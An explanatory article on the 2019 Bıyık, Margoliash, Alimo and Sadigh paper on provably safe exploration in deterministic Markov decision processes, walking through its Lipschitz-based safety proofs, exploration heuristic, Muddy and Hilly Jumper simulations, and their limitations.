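# Safe exploration with unknown transitions: the 2019 paper by Bıyık, Margoliash, Alimo and Sadigh

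## What the paper asks and what it means by a safe state

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) is a robotics paper about how a machine can learn what its actions do without getting stuck or wrecked. Its authors are Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University, Shahrouz Ryan Alimo of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and Jonathan Margoliash of both JPL and the University of California San Diego. They presented it at the American Control Conference in Philadelphia in July 2019. JPL funded the work under a NASA contract, and the Toyota Research Institute contributed some money.

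Bıyık was then a doctoral student of Sadigh's. According to his curriculum vitae, he has been an assistant professor at the University of Southern California since August 2023. Most of his research is about how robots learn from human feedback. *Multi-fingered Robots Could Transform Shipboard Operations and Autonomous Maintenance* (Tang, 2026) describes his newest project, which uses demonstrations and spoken corrections to train robot hands.

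In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit was driving beside a low plateau when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. NASA tried for months to free it without success, and in January 2010 declared it a stationary science platform. Spirit had human drivers on Earth, but suppose a rover had to learn for itself how each command would move it on each patch of ground, starting from a small area it already knew. This rover would face the kind of problem the paper studies. It would have to learn about the rest of the ground in as few moves as possible, without ever driving onto a patch it could not leave.

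### The model

Bıyık and colleagues describe the robot and its surroundings as a deterministic Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for what follows from each action. A state describes the robot's situation at one moment, in enough detail that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. For a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, they suggest a list of numbers giving its pitch, yaw, roll, velocities and height. An action would be a set of rotor speeds held for a short fixed interval.

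The rule is the transition function f, which takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state, f(s, a). "Deterministic" means that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one try is enough to learn the result of that combination. Most MDPs in machine learning also include a reward for the machine to collect, but this one has none because the robot's only task is to explore.

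The robot does not know f and has only a list T of known transitions, which are triples (s, a, s′) recording that action a in state s leads to s′. The algorithm needs finitely many states and actions, so Bıyık et al. divide continuous ones into a fine grid. Even then, the robot cannot complete the list by trying every action in every state, because some of the missing transitions are ones it must never make. It has to infer the results of untried moves from those it has tried.

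Lipschitz continuity provides one. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes, and the Lipschitz constant is that limit. The authors assume two such limits, where d stands for distance (usually ordinary straight-line distance):

d(f(s, a), f(s′, a)) ≤ L_s · d(s, s′)

d(f(s, a), f(s, a′)) ≤ L_a · d(a, a′)

The first line covers the same action from two states, and the second covers two actions from the same state. Suppose L_s is 1.5 and a certain command is known to take a rover from point P to point Q. If the rover executes the same command 20 centimetres from P, it must end up within 30 centimetres of Q, and it can infer this without trying the command there.

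Bıyık and colleagues assume that someone has estimated both constants beforehand. An estimate that is too high keeps the inequalities true and only reduces efficiency. They call the requirement mild and expect most domains to meet it, which seems a little hasty for a rover. A crust might hold at one spot and give way ten centimetres further on. A command to drive one metre forward would then move the rover a metre from the first spot but leave it stuck at the second. The two end points lie 90 centimetres apart, so L_s has to be at least 9. With a constant that large, the rover can infer very little about nearby spots from one known move.

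### Why trial and error fails, and what the robot must start with

Many methods for exploring an unknown MDP favour the states that the robot has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that these methods' guarantees depend on ergodicity, the assumption that some course of action leads from any state to any other. They write that in an ergodic world "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again, so its world is not ergodic. If there are traps, a robot that favours unvisited states will eventually enter one, and it can then no longer use what it has learned.

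Caution alone does not solve this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to know which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result there. The rover is in a similar position if it knows nothing at all, because any move might trap it and it learns nothing by staying still.

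The Lipschitz constants only limit the distance between two outcomes, so the robot must already know at least one outcome before it takes its first step. If T is empty, every state remains a possible result of every action. The robot also needs a safe starting location. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" without one.

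Bıyık and colleagues therefore give the robot an initial safe set, S_0, which contains its starting state, and an initial list of known transitions, T_0. The transitions in T_0 must let the robot get from any state in S_0 to any other. For the quadrotor, S_0 might be a collection of hovering positions.

This assumption lets the robot move about within S_0, but it does not guarantee that the robot can ever prove anything beyond S_0. An initial set with just one state meets the requirement trivially, even if T_0 is empty, and a robot that knew so little could not justify a single move. For cases where nobody can supply all the routes inside S_0, Bıyık et al. also mention a looser requirement that every state in S_0 have some action that is uncertain but safe, though exploration may then be less efficient.

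### The definition of safety

Bıyık et al. define a state s as safe with respect to S_0 and T if some recovery algorithm can use T and the Lipschitz assumptions to "confidently produce actions" that bring the robot from s into S_0 in finitely many steps. An action is safe in a given state if every outcome possible under T and the Lipschitz assumptions is a safe state.

So safety here depends on what the robot knows as well as on the ground. It is not enough that a way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel have an example that shows why. A robot is sure that it could return from a certain state, but it thinks it equally likely that the way back runs through one neighbouring state or through another. They judge it unsafe to go there, even though a return route certainly exists. The 2019 definition gives the same verdict if a wrong guess could strand the robot, since no algorithm could then choose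 the right turning with confidence. (Moldovan and Abbeel ask for a return with some chosen probability, whereas Bıyık and colleagues allow no exceptions.)

However, the robot does not have to know its whole route home in advance. It may take a step whose result it cannot predict, as long as it knows a way back from every state where it might land. A state that is safe given the transitions the robot knows also stays safe as it learns more of them.

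The definition doesn't specify what it means to produce actions "confidently", and Bıyık and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody could compute with it as it stands. Their proof method replaces it with a set that a computer can calculate.

### Three sets that are easy to confuse

The designers provide the initial safe set S_0. The proven safe set S_i contains every state that the robot can show, from what it knows after step i, to be recoverable. The full set of recoverable states contains every state from which some sequence of actions leads into S_0, whether or not the robot could work that sequence out. Each set lies inside the next. The robot can calculate S_i but normally not the full recoverable set, because that would require knowing f.

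In the paper's "Muddy Jumper" simulation, for example, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the centre. Beyond that, mud shortens the jumps more and more, and from 9 units outwards the robot cannot move at all. The simulation has 101 states, spaced 0.2 units apart from −10 to 10. The 31 states on firm ground form the initial safe set. The 89 states from −8.8 to 8.8 are recoverable, and the other 12 are traps. The proven safe set grows outwards from the initial 31 states and can never exceed the 89 recoverable ones.

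A state outside S_i may be harmless. Position 8, for example, is recoverable from the beginning, meaning a robot there could get back, but the robot has to treat it as off limits until it has proof of this.

### Hard cases

If the rover could drive onto a docking platform where nothing would ever damage it, but which it could not leave, the dock would be unsafe by this definition. Spirit's sand trap was partly like that. After the rover got stuck, its team began tracking tiny wobbles in the rotation of Mars, an experiment that needs a stationary vehicle, but the Martian winter also threatened the rover because its tilt reduced the sunlight it received. The designers can't make the dock count as safe by adding it to S_0, because the robot has to know a route between any two states in S_0 and there is no route out of the dock.

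Suppose a ditch bends the rover's axle, but the rover can still climb out. If the state includes only the rover's position, the ditch is safe because the rover can get home. To make the ditch count as unsafe, the designers have to build the damage into the transitions. They could add the axle's condition to the state and let S_0 contain only states with a sound axle. The ditch would then lead to "bent axle" states, from which no sequence of actions returns to S_0.

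That repair causes a problem if the state tracks wear exactly. Wheels wear a little with every metre and wear does not reverse, so no drive could end in the condition in which it began, and every drive would be unsafe. Putting several levels of wear into S_0 would not help, because the robot would need a known route from the more worn states to the less worn ones. The designers could record only whether a part is sound or broken, but then two nearly identical approaches to the ditch might end in very different states, and a modest Lipschitz constant rules out such sudden changes. The definition works best where the danger is getting stuck, as it is in the mud.

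Turchetta and colleagues take a common alternative approach, which treats safety as a measured quantity that must stay above a threshold. Their robot knows how its actions move it but not the value of some safety feature at each state, so it takes noisy measurements of that feature as it explores. With a suitable feature, a threshold rules out the damaging ditch directly. A threshold alone would accept the dock, and it can also accept a state from which damage is unavoidable. For example, a quadrotor two metres up and falling fast still has an acceptable height, although no rotor speeds can prevent a crash. Requiring recoverability excludes that state before anything has broken. Turchetta and colleagues handle such cases by also requiring a safe way back.

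Bıyık and colleagues argue that a suitable measured quantity is hard to derive for many robotics tasks, so they drop it. Designers then don't have to put a number on danger, but they still have to decide what the state includes. As the ditch example shows, much of the judgement about harm is made in that decision.

### The formal goal

The authors' formal goal is to choose a sequence of m actions that maximises

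|S_m| / m

where |S_m| is the number of states that the robot has proven safe after m actions. The constraint is that every action must take the robot to a state that is already in its proven safe set. The proof has to come before the visit.

The ratio makes sense only if m is fixed in advance. In Muddy Jumper, counting just the sampled positions, a robot that stops after one action has proven at least the original 31 states safe, for a score of 31 or more. After three actions it can have proven at most 89 safe, for a score below 30. If the robot could choose m, the best plan would be to stop almost at once. With m fixed, dividing by it doesn't affect which plan is best, and the goal is to prove as many states safe as possible in m actions.

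The count also includes states that the robot may never be able to visit, because a state belongs to the proven safe set if there is a proven way back from it. A ledge from which the rover could certainly roll down to its starting area would count even if the rover could not climb up to it. Turchetta and colleagues, by contrast, count a state only if the robot can also reach it safely.

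## How the method proves that a state is safe

### From known moves to possible outcomes

Before the robot can call a state safe, it has to work out where an action it has never tried there might take it. Suppose it wants to know about action a in state s, and it has a record that another action a′, in another state s′, led to f(s′, a′). Now picture a third move, action a from state s′. This move shares its action with the untried one, so their outcomes are at most L_s · d(s, s′) apart. It shares its starting state with the recorded one, so those two outcomes are at most L_a · d(a, a′) apart. By the triangle inequality, a direct distance is never longer than a detour, which gives

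d(f(s, a), f(s′, a′)) ≤ L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

The robot never has to make the third move. The unknown outcome must lie in a ball around the recorded one (an interval on a line, a disc on a plane), and the right-hand side is the ball's radius.

Each known transition gives such a ball, and the true outcome lies inside all of them. Their intersection is the possible-outcome set, f_u(s, a). If the robot has already tried a in s, one ball has radius zero, so only one outcome is possible. Each new transition adds a ball, so the set can shrink but never grow.

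### The expansion rule and its proof

Let S be a set of states that the robot already knows to be safe. Bıyık and colleagues add a state to S if at least one action there has all its possible outcomes inside S:

E(S) = S ∪ {s : f_u(s, a) ⊆ S for some action a}

The robot applies this rule to S, then to the enlarged set, and repeats until a pass adds no new states. The process always ends because there are finitely many states.

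Bıyık et al. prove in their Theorem 1 that if S is safe, so is E(S). A state in E(S) either belonged to S already or has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in S. In the second case, the robot takes that action. It may not know which state in S it will reach, but every state in S has a way home.

The method starts from S_0 and adds states in passes. A state added on the third pass has an action that is guaranteed to lead to S_0 or to a state added on one of the first two passes. The robot can therefore return to S_0 from it in at most three steps, choosing each action after seeing where the previous one led.

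The same reasoning applies to a whole run. The robot begins in S_0 and tries an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the proven safe set, so it always reaches a state with a proven way back. What it learns during the run can only shrink the sets of possible outcomes, so earlier proofs still hold.

### A worked example

In the Muddy Jumper simulation, the robot's position is s and an action a is a jump of up to 12 units in either direction:

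f(s, a) = s + a(1 − ψ(s))

Here ψ(s) is the damping from the mud. It rises linearly from 0 at 3 units from the centre to 1 at 9 units, so a jump at position 6 covers half its intended distance.

The tightest constants are L_a = 1 and L_s = 3. L_s is 3 because moving the start by one unit has two effects on the landing point. It moves the landing point by one unit directly, and it can also change the damping by a sixth, which adds another two units for a jump of 12.

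The authors do not list the transitions the robot starts with, so assume that it knows every jump that begins and ends in the initial safe set, from −3 to 3. (Their assumptions allow much less. If the robot knew only jumps of 0.2 to the left and right, it could not prove even 3.2 safe at first, and would have to practise longer jumps on firm ground.)

The transition f(3, −3) = 0 is known. Position 4 is one unit from position 3, so taking the action −3 from position 4 must land the robot within 3 units of 0. Every position from −3 to 3 is in the initial safe set, so 4 is safe. The same argument covers all positions between 3 and 4, and their mirror images on the left.

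On the next pass the safe set runs from −4 to 4. From 4.2 the same jump is guaranteed to land within 3.6 units of 0, so 4.2 is safe too. Another pass adds 4.4, from which the jump lands within 4.2 units of 0. From 4.6 the jump could land as far as 4.8 units from 0, outside the proven set, so the expansion stops. The robot has now proven 45 states safe, up from 31, without moving.

The robot needs new data to get further. A jump of 1 from position 3 must land between 2 and 4, so the robot may try it. It arrives at 4, where it tries a = −3.6. The possible outcomes run from −3.6 to 2.4, all proven safe, and the true outcome is 4 − 3.6 × 5/6 = 1.

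This one result proves every state up to 5.4 safe. Overlapping balls help at position 5.2, for example. For the action −5.2, the known transition f(3, −5.2) = −2.2 allows landing points from −8.8 to 4.4, and the new transition, f(4, −3.6) = 1, allows points from −4.2 to 6.2. Neither range fits inside the proven set, which still runs from −4.4 to 4.4, but their overlap, from −4.2 to 4.4, does. On the left, where the robot has made no new jumps, the set grows only to −4.6. A jump of 3.4 from there must land between −4.4 and 5.2, a range the robot has now proven safe.

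The rule counts only states proven safe in earlier passes, which matters at the edge of the trap. Suppose the robot has proven everything up to 8.8 safe and has found that its hardest jump back from 8.8, −12, takes it to 8.4. From position 9, the same jump must land between 7.8 and 9. If position 9 could count towards its own proof, the rule would accept it as safe. In fact, a robot at 9 can't move, so the jump would leave it at 9.

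Two parts of the paper's printed pseudocode differ from its formulas, and an implementation should follow the formulas. The line that updates the possible outcomes measures distance from the state where the robot landed, but it should measure from the state where the robot took the action. After the jump from 4 to 1, the printed line would imply that a jump of −3.6 from position 1 leaves the robot at 1, when it leads to −2.6. The procedure for choosing actions also omits the check that every possible outcome is safe, and the safety guarantee depends on that check.

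### What the deterministic guarantee requires

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) describe a deterministic guarantee as one that "always holds and not only with high probability". Here, such a guarantee means that the robot will never enter a trap, but only if the proof's premises are true.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, accept that engineers usually cannot prove such premises. They ask instead for premises that an engineer can judge as realistic or not, and they think a limit on how fast something changes is one. They relied on such limits to tune the steering controller of a real test car.

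The 2019 method also requires transitions to repeat exactly and to be observed exactly. It treats a recorded transition as permanently true, so a gust of wind or a poor position reading can introduce an error into T. Bıyık et al. write that the method would lose its deterministic guarantee if it were extended to random environments or disturbances.

That seems too pessimistic when the errors have a known limit. Fiedler and colleagues study a related problem, in which an algorithm may test only settings whose unknown value stays above a threshold. They subtract the largest possible measurement error before applying the Lipschitz bound, and their guarantee is still deterministic.

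A similar margin should work here. If every landing can miss its nominal point by up to 0.1, the radius of each ball has to grow by 0.2, because both the recorded landing and the next one may be off. Errors in reading positions require a larger margin. An error of up to 0.1 can affect the start and end of the recorded jump and the robot's present position, and L_s multiplies the errors in the start and the present position. In Muddy Jumper, the radius would grow by 0.7. If the noise has no upper limit, no margin is large enough, and only a probabilistic guarantee is possible.

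The Lipschitz constants are harder to check. The table shows how far the Muddy Jumper robot could extend its safe set before its first move if its designers supplied different values of L_s.

| L_s supplied | Furthest state accepted | States accepted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (too small) | ±10 | 101, including all 12 traps |
| 3 (exact) | ±4.4 | 45 |
| 6 (too large) | ±3.4 | 35 |
| 16 (too large) | ±3 | 31, the initial set |

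With L_s = 1, the robot would accept a jump from 0 to 9 as its first move and never move again. It could not detect the error from its initial data, because f(s, a) = s + a on firm ground and every transition in the initial safe set therefore fits a constant of 1. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, suggest estimating the constant statistically from the steepest slopes in recorded data. That can work only if the data includes some of the steep places, which a robot that has stayed on safe ground may not have recorded.

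Fiedler and colleagues measured how a comparable mistake affects SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm for the problem they study. SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, which roughly measures how complicated the function is. With the true value, none of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. When they supplied a value that was too small, 1,338 runs did, although they had set the algorithm to allow a failure rate of 1 per cent.

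An overestimate of L_s is safe, but it can stop exploration completely, which is worse than the loss of efficiency that Bıyık and colleagues mention. With L_s = 16, even position 3.2 fails, because its possible landing points for the action −3 stretch from −3.2 to 3.2. The robot already knows every jump that stays inside the initial set and can't justify any jump that leaves it, so it stops exploring. Yang et al. measured the same kind of halt in a similar algorithm.

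### Cliffs and collisions

Bıyık et al. call their continuity assumption mild, but it fits a cliff even less well than it fits a weak crust. Suppose a command drives a rover one metre forward, stopping it just short of a 20-metre drop, while the same command from two centimetres further on sends it over. If the state includes height, the two outcomes are at least 20 metres apart, so L_s must be at least 1,000.

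A finite grid has only finitely many pairs of states, so some constant always satisfies the assumption, but it may be too large to be useful. With L_s = 1,000 and grid points two centimetres apart, knowing exactly what an action does at one point still leaves its outcome at the next point uncertain within a radius of 20 metres. Because the same constant has to hold everywhere, a single cliff makes the rover this cautious even in the middle of a plain. In the paper's second simulation, no finite constant holds over the whole line, so the simulation uses one that is valid around the central region.

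Collisions cause the same problem because they change velocity suddenly. A quadrotor flying towards a wall at two metres per second travels 20 centimetres during an action that lasts a tenth of a second. If it starts 20.1 centimetres from the wall, it is still flying forward when the action ends, but if it starts 19.9 centimetres away, it has hit the wall and may be moving backwards. Velocity is part of the quadrotor's state, so a difference of two millimetres at the start can become a difference of more than two metres per second. *ContactNets*, a 2020 paper by Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, reports that common methods which assume continuous motion make unrealistic predictions about impacts and about objects that stick because of friction.

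So calling the assumption "mild" is much more reasonable for a robot in gradually deepening mud than for one among cliffs and walls. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) refer to "strong smoothness assumptions" in earlier work on safe exploration. But the robot needs some assumption of this kind. Yang et al. argue formally that the safe region can grow only if data from inside it reduces the uncertainty outside.

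### Between the grid points

Theorem 1 covers a finite MDP, in which every action leads to one of the listed states. In Muddy Jumper, positions are continuous, and many jumps land between the sampled positions. For example, from position 4, the action −3.4 takes the robot to about 1.17. The program adds such states to its list as the robot visits them.

A check of only the sampled states can miss points between them where the robot might land. Suppose a jump could take the robot as far as 4.5, and the robot has proven the samples up to 4.4 safe but not 4.6. The check passes because every sample within reach is proven safe, yet the robot may land at 4.5, which it hasn't proven safe. The paper gives no bound on what can happen between samples.

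The Lipschitz constant could be used to extend the proof to positions between the samples. No position is more than 0.1 from a sample, so the same jump from an unsampled position lands within 0.3 of where it would land from the nearest sample. The method would need to add 0.3 to every radius and require the whole interval of landing points to lie within the positions already proven safe. In the worked example, the first expansion would then stop at 4.2 instead of 4.4.

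### What the paper does not prove

By Theorem 1, every state the robot accepts is safe. However, the robot may never accept some recoverable states. For example, in Muddy Jumper with L_s = 16, all the theorem's premises hold and 89 states are recoverable, but the robot never gets beyond the first 31.

The possible-outcome set can also include outcomes that the Lipschitz constant rules out, because the method compares each untried action only with recorded transitions and does not check whether the remaining possibilities for all the untried actions are consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues show that removing all of these outcomes is at least as hard as a classic computing problem with no known fast solution. Keeping some of them is cautious, but the method may then fail to prove that a recoverable state is recoverable.

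A weaker result follows for a finite MDP, although the paper doesn't state it. The algorithm always chooses an action it can learn from over one it can't, and there are only finitely many such actions, so it eventually tries every action that it can prove safe in every state it can reach. Another robot with the same initial knowledge, constants and expansion rule could not prove more by taking a different route.

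Turchetta and colleagues prove that their algorithm explores the whole safely reachable part of its MDP, but they assume the transitions are known from the start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that a different algorithm explores as much as it safely can, up to a chosen tolerance, when the dynamics are unknown.

Bıyık and colleagues don't prove anything about speed either. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove that a robot that knows its transitions but not which states are safe will finish its exploration phase in at most D × |S| × N moves. D is the longest trip the robot might need between two states it has certified as safe, |S| is the number of states, and N is the number of measurements needed to make its estimate at one state accurate enough.

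For the 2019 algorithm, the only comparable limit comes from counting state-action pairs. The Muddy Jumper grid has 101 states and 121 actions, so a robot that always landed on the grid would run out of new pairs to try after at most 12,221 trials. This limit is far too loose to show that the method is efficient, and the paper supports that claim with simulations instead.

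## How the method chooses where to explore, and how it did in simulation

Once the robot has worked out which states are safe, it usually has many safe actions that it hasn't tried. Since the goal is to prove as much as possible in a fixed number of actions, the robot needs a way to predict which action will be most useful.

### Uncertainty reduction

An action is certain in a given state if its outcome is in the robot's list of known transitions, and uncertain otherwise. Trying an uncertain action adds one transition to the list, which can shrink the sets of possible outcomes for many other state-action pairs. Bıyık and colleagues score each uncertain action by how much they expect trying it to shrink these sets.

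Take an untried action a in state s, and let U be its possible-outcome set, f_u(s, a). For each outcome s″ in U, the robot calculates what it would gain by learning that a leads to s″:

R(s″) = Σ ( |f_u(s′, a′)| before − |f_u(s′, a′)| after )

The sum runs over every state-action pair (s′, a′), and "after" means after adding (s, a, s″) to the known transitions. The uncertainty reduction is the average of these gains:

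Δ(s, a) = (1 / |U|) · Σ R(s″), summed over all s″ in U

If an action has three possible outcomes, for example, and they would rule out 20, 30 and 70 possibilities, its uncertainty reduction is 40.

The average gives every possible outcome the same weight. The transitions are deterministic, so the weights represent the robot's uncertainty, not randomness in the ground. Bıyık et al. choose equal weights for simplicity and note that other probability models would work. In Muddy Jumper, a jump of 1 from position 3 could land anywhere from 2 to 4 as far as the robot knows, but it actually lands at 4, the end of the range. Equal weights give that outcome a probability of only 1 in 11. A poor guess like this can slow exploration but can't make it unsafe, because the safety check covers every possible outcome regardless of its weight.

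### Why not aim for growth directly?

The more obvious score is the expected growth of the proven safe set. For each possible outcome of a test, the robot would count how many new states it could prove safe, then average the counts. This score matches the formal goal, but it often gives the robot no basis for choosing a test.

In the worked example from Muddy Jumper, the expected growth is zero for every action available at the start, because no single test can prove a new state safe. Before its first move, the robot has proven everything within 4.4 units of the centre safe, and its known jumps can take it anywhere from −3 to 3. The next state to prove on the right is 4.6. Any test is at least 1.6 units from there, and L_s is 3, so the result leaves an uncertainty of at least 4.8 units either way about where a jump from 4.6 would land. That range is at least 9.6 units wide, and overlapping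 the ranges from several such tests can't make it narrower, so it can't fit inside the proven zone, which is 8.8 units wide.

At this point, the tests still differ in how much they reduce uncertainty. The jump of 1 from position 3 has 11 possible outcomes on the grid, so trying it rules out 10 of them, as well as some outcomes of other jumps. It also takes the robot to position 4, where one more test extends the proven set to 5.4.

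The score also has a weakness, because it counts all state-action pairs equally. Ruling out a landing point for a jump that starts in the deepest mud raises the score as much as ruling one out at the edge of the safe set, although nothing the robot learns could make the deepest mud safe. Murali and colleagues use a compromise, in which the robot first picks out the certified states from which one move could take it to a state that may be safe but isn't yet certified, then goes to whichever of these it is most uncertain about.

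### The greedy score

The best test may be far away, and the moves needed to get there use up actions. Bıyık and colleagues therefore divide by the number of steps:

score = Δ(s, a) / (k + 1)

where k is the number of moves on the shortest known route from the robot's present state to s, and the extra 1 is the test itself. The robot picks the highest score among the tests that have a known route and whose possible outcomes all lie in the proven safe set.

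Suppose one test would remove 40 possibilities and takes one step, while another would remove 150 but takes five steps, four to get there and one for the test. The scores are 40 and 30 possibilities per step, so the robot takes the nearer test. The rule is greedy, meaning it picks the test with the best immediate return without accounting for where that test will leave the robot for the next one. Bıyık and colleagues considered optimizing over sequences of several uncertain actions but found it too hard to compute, and they suggest it as a possible improvement.

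For the same reason, the route to a test may include only actions whose outcomes the robot already knows. The robot learns nothing until the test itself, so only the length of the route matters.

This restriction limits the planner's choices when the robot in the worked example first lands on position 4. The robot has no record of any jump from there and can't even be sure that a jump of length zero would leave it in place, so the planner can compare only the actions available at position 4. If the robot then jumps back to 1, its known routes are available again, and it can return to 4 by way of 3. Another test at 4 would take three steps, so that test would have to remove more than three times as many possibilities as a test at position 1.

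The situation is worse if the robot lands between sampled positions. The jump of −3.4 from position 4 takes it to about 1.17, where it again has no recorded jumps. Every jump on firm ground is a multiple of 0.2 units long, so such jumps alone will never return it to a sampled position, where its known routes begin. On continuous ground, dividing by travel time may therefore have little effect for long stretches of a run, because the robot has no known routes to compare.

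### One round of the algorithm

The designers supply the two Lipschitz constants, the initial safe set, the initial transitions, the starting state and the number of rounds. The robot calculates the possible-outcome set for every state-action pair, and then repeats these steps:

1. It looks for untried actions that have only one possible outcome left and adds them to the known transitions. Suppose the robot knows that from position 0 a jump of 0 leads to 0 and a jump of 3 leads to 3. With L_a = 1, a jump of 1 must land within 1 unit of 0 and within 2 units of 3, so it must land at exactly 1.
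2. It expands the proven safe set until no more states qualify.
3. It calculates the score of each test and picks the highest.
4. It follows the known route to the chosen state and tries the uncertain action there.
5. It records the result and shrinks the possible-outcome sets.

One round can therefore include many moves. If the robot can learn nothing more from any safe, reachable test, every score is zero and the selection procedure as printed in the paper returns no action, so a working program needs a stopping rule.

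The two pseudocode errors mentioned earlier affect steps 3 and 5. Step 3 omits a safety check, so a robot following it could jump 12 units from the centre of Muddy Jumper into the mud, where it can't move. The simulated robot took only safe actions, which suggests that the program used in the simulation included the check.

The wrong distance appears in step 5 but not in the procedure that predicts the effect of a test, so a program that implemented both as printed would carry out a different reduction from the one it predicted.

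### The simulations

Bıyık et al. compared their algorithm with three baselines, all of which expand the proven safe set in the same way and differ only in how they choose actions:

- Random exploration picks from all the actions, safe or not.
- Random safe exploration picks from the actions that are proven safe in the present state.
- Growth-seeking exploration maximizes the expected growth of the safe set. When that is zero for every action, it takes the safe action that should bring the robot closest to the nearest edge of the safe set.

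They plotted the size of the proven safe set and the total uncertainty against the number of actions. Total uncertainty is the number of possible outcomes summed over all the state-action pairs in the original grid. The size of the safe set is the better test, because their algorithm is designed to reduce total uncertainty and so has some advantage on that measure.

The two environments have these settings:

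| | Muddy Jumper | Hilly Jumper |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled positions | 101, spaced 0.2 apart | 139, spaced 0.1 apart |
| Actions | 121, up to 12 units long | 7, up to 0.3 units long |
| L_s | 3 | 1.4 |
| L_a | 1 | 1 |
| Initial safe set | ±3 (31 states) | ±1.2 (25 states) |
| Largest possible safe set | ±8.8 (89 states) | ±6.6 (133 states) |

In Muddy Jumper, random exploration reduced uncertainty quickly because the robot could make very long jumps, but it got trapped after a few actions. The simulation's settings imply a similar run length. From any position outside the traps, about a quarter of the 121 jumps would land the robot where it can't move, so an average run should last about four actions.

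The new algorithm expanded the safe set more efficiently than the baselines. Growth-seeking exploration did well at first, then slowed so much that random safe exploration, averaged over ten runs, overtook it. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the growth-seeking robot often got stuck at positions outside the original samples, where it could plan only its next action. A robot using the new algorithm faces the same restriction, but the algorithm gives a score above zero to any uncertain action the robot could try, so the robot always has some basis for choosing.

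### Hilly Jumper

In the second environment the robot jumps along a line over hills, and the slope shifts each landing:

f(s, a) = s + a − h′(s)

Here h is the height of the ground and h′ its slope. The ground is flat within 1.2 units of the centre. Further out, with x standing for s − 1.2 on the right and s + 1.2 on the left,

h(s) = x²/32 − x⁴/1024

h′(s) = x/16 − x³/256

To the right of the flat part, the ground rises to a crest at 5.2 and then falls away more and more steeply. Before the crest, the slope pushes the robot back towards the centre by less than 0.1 units per jump. Past the crest, the robot slides outwards. At 6.6 the slide is about 0.28 units, so a full jump of 0.3 towards the centre still gains about 0.02. At 6.7 the slide is about 0.31, so the robot can't get back.

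The slope steepens without limit, so the L_s of 1.4 is valid only within about 7.5 units of the centre, but that range includes all the sampled positions.

In Hilly Jumper, random exploration never crashed. To reach a trap from the centre, the robot would need at least 20 full-length jumps outwards, and the slope would push it back for most of the way. Random exploration also did better than random safe exploration (both averaged over ten runs), since the safety rule only limited the robot's choices. Because a robot with no safeguards also survives, Hilly Jumper is mostly a test of efficiency and can't show much about the value of the safety guarantee.

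Growth-seeking exploration again began well and then stalled. It extended the safe set to −6.2 on the left but only to 1.7 on the right, covering 80 of the 133 recoverable states if only sampled positions count. Bıyık et al. ran it for 2,000 actions and found that after the 220th the robot never left a narrow strip by the left edge (printed as 6.10 to 6.20, evidently without its minus signs). The robot stayed there because it tried to expand the safe set from the strip whenever that seemed possible, and otherwise its fallback rule sent it to the nearest edge, which was the same one.

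Each test reduces the uncertainty nearby, so staying in one place becomes less and less rewarding for the new algorithm. In simulation it did better than all three baselines, but no method found the whole safe set within 600 actions. Bıyık et al. attribute this partly to the spacing of the samples. That is plausible, because near the outer limit the robot's best jump gains only a few hundredths of a unit, while an exact measurement at one sampled position leaves an uncertainty of ±0.14 units at the next.

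### How strong is this evidence?

The comparison with random safe exploration is the most convincing. Both methods prove states safe in the same way and obey the same safety rule, so the difference in their results must come from how they choose actions. This difference appears in both environments.

The growth-seeking baseline is less informative because its performance depends so much on its fallback rule. A robot that went to the least explored edge when it ran out of promising tests, or that switched to uncertainty reduction, might not have got stuck on the left in Hilly Jumper. Bıyık and colleagues say that the baseline would need a way to recognize when no more growth is possible and move on to unexplored regions. The results show that this version of growth-seeking fails, but the idea might work better with another fallback.

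None of the baselines is an earlier published method. This is partly excusable because some earlier algorithms, such as that of Turchetta and colleagues, require the transitions to be known in advance. Murali and colleagues studied a problem closer to earlier work, so they could compare their algorithm with a published one on random grids and on a map of real Martian terrain.

The paper also presents its results as curves, without a table of how many actions each method needed to reach a given size, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. Both environments are simulated lines with exact measurements and valid Lipschitz constants. Under those conditions, the safe methods were guaranteed to avoid the traps if the samples were fine enough, so the simulations don't test whether the premises would hold on a real robot.

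### Computing cost and dimension

Choosing a test takes a lot of calculation. The robot has up to |S| · |A| tests to consider, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Each test may have up to |S| possible outcomes. For each of those, the robot has to update the possible-outcome sets of all |S| · |A| pairs, and each set may contain up to |S| states. A program that did all this in the plainest way would need up to

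|S|⁴ · |A|²

elementary operations for a single decision. That is about 18 billion for Hilly Jumper and 1.5 trillion for Muddy Jumper, before counting the extra states that the program adds as the robot lands between samples.

These are upper limits, and a well-written program would stay well below them. Most possible-outcome sets are much smaller than the whole state space, and on a line the program can store each one as a pair of end points, which removes one factor of |S|. Bıyık and colleagues also point out that many processors can share the work. But halving the spacing between states multiplies the limit by 16, so fixing the sampling problem in Hilly Jumper with a finer grid would take much more computation.

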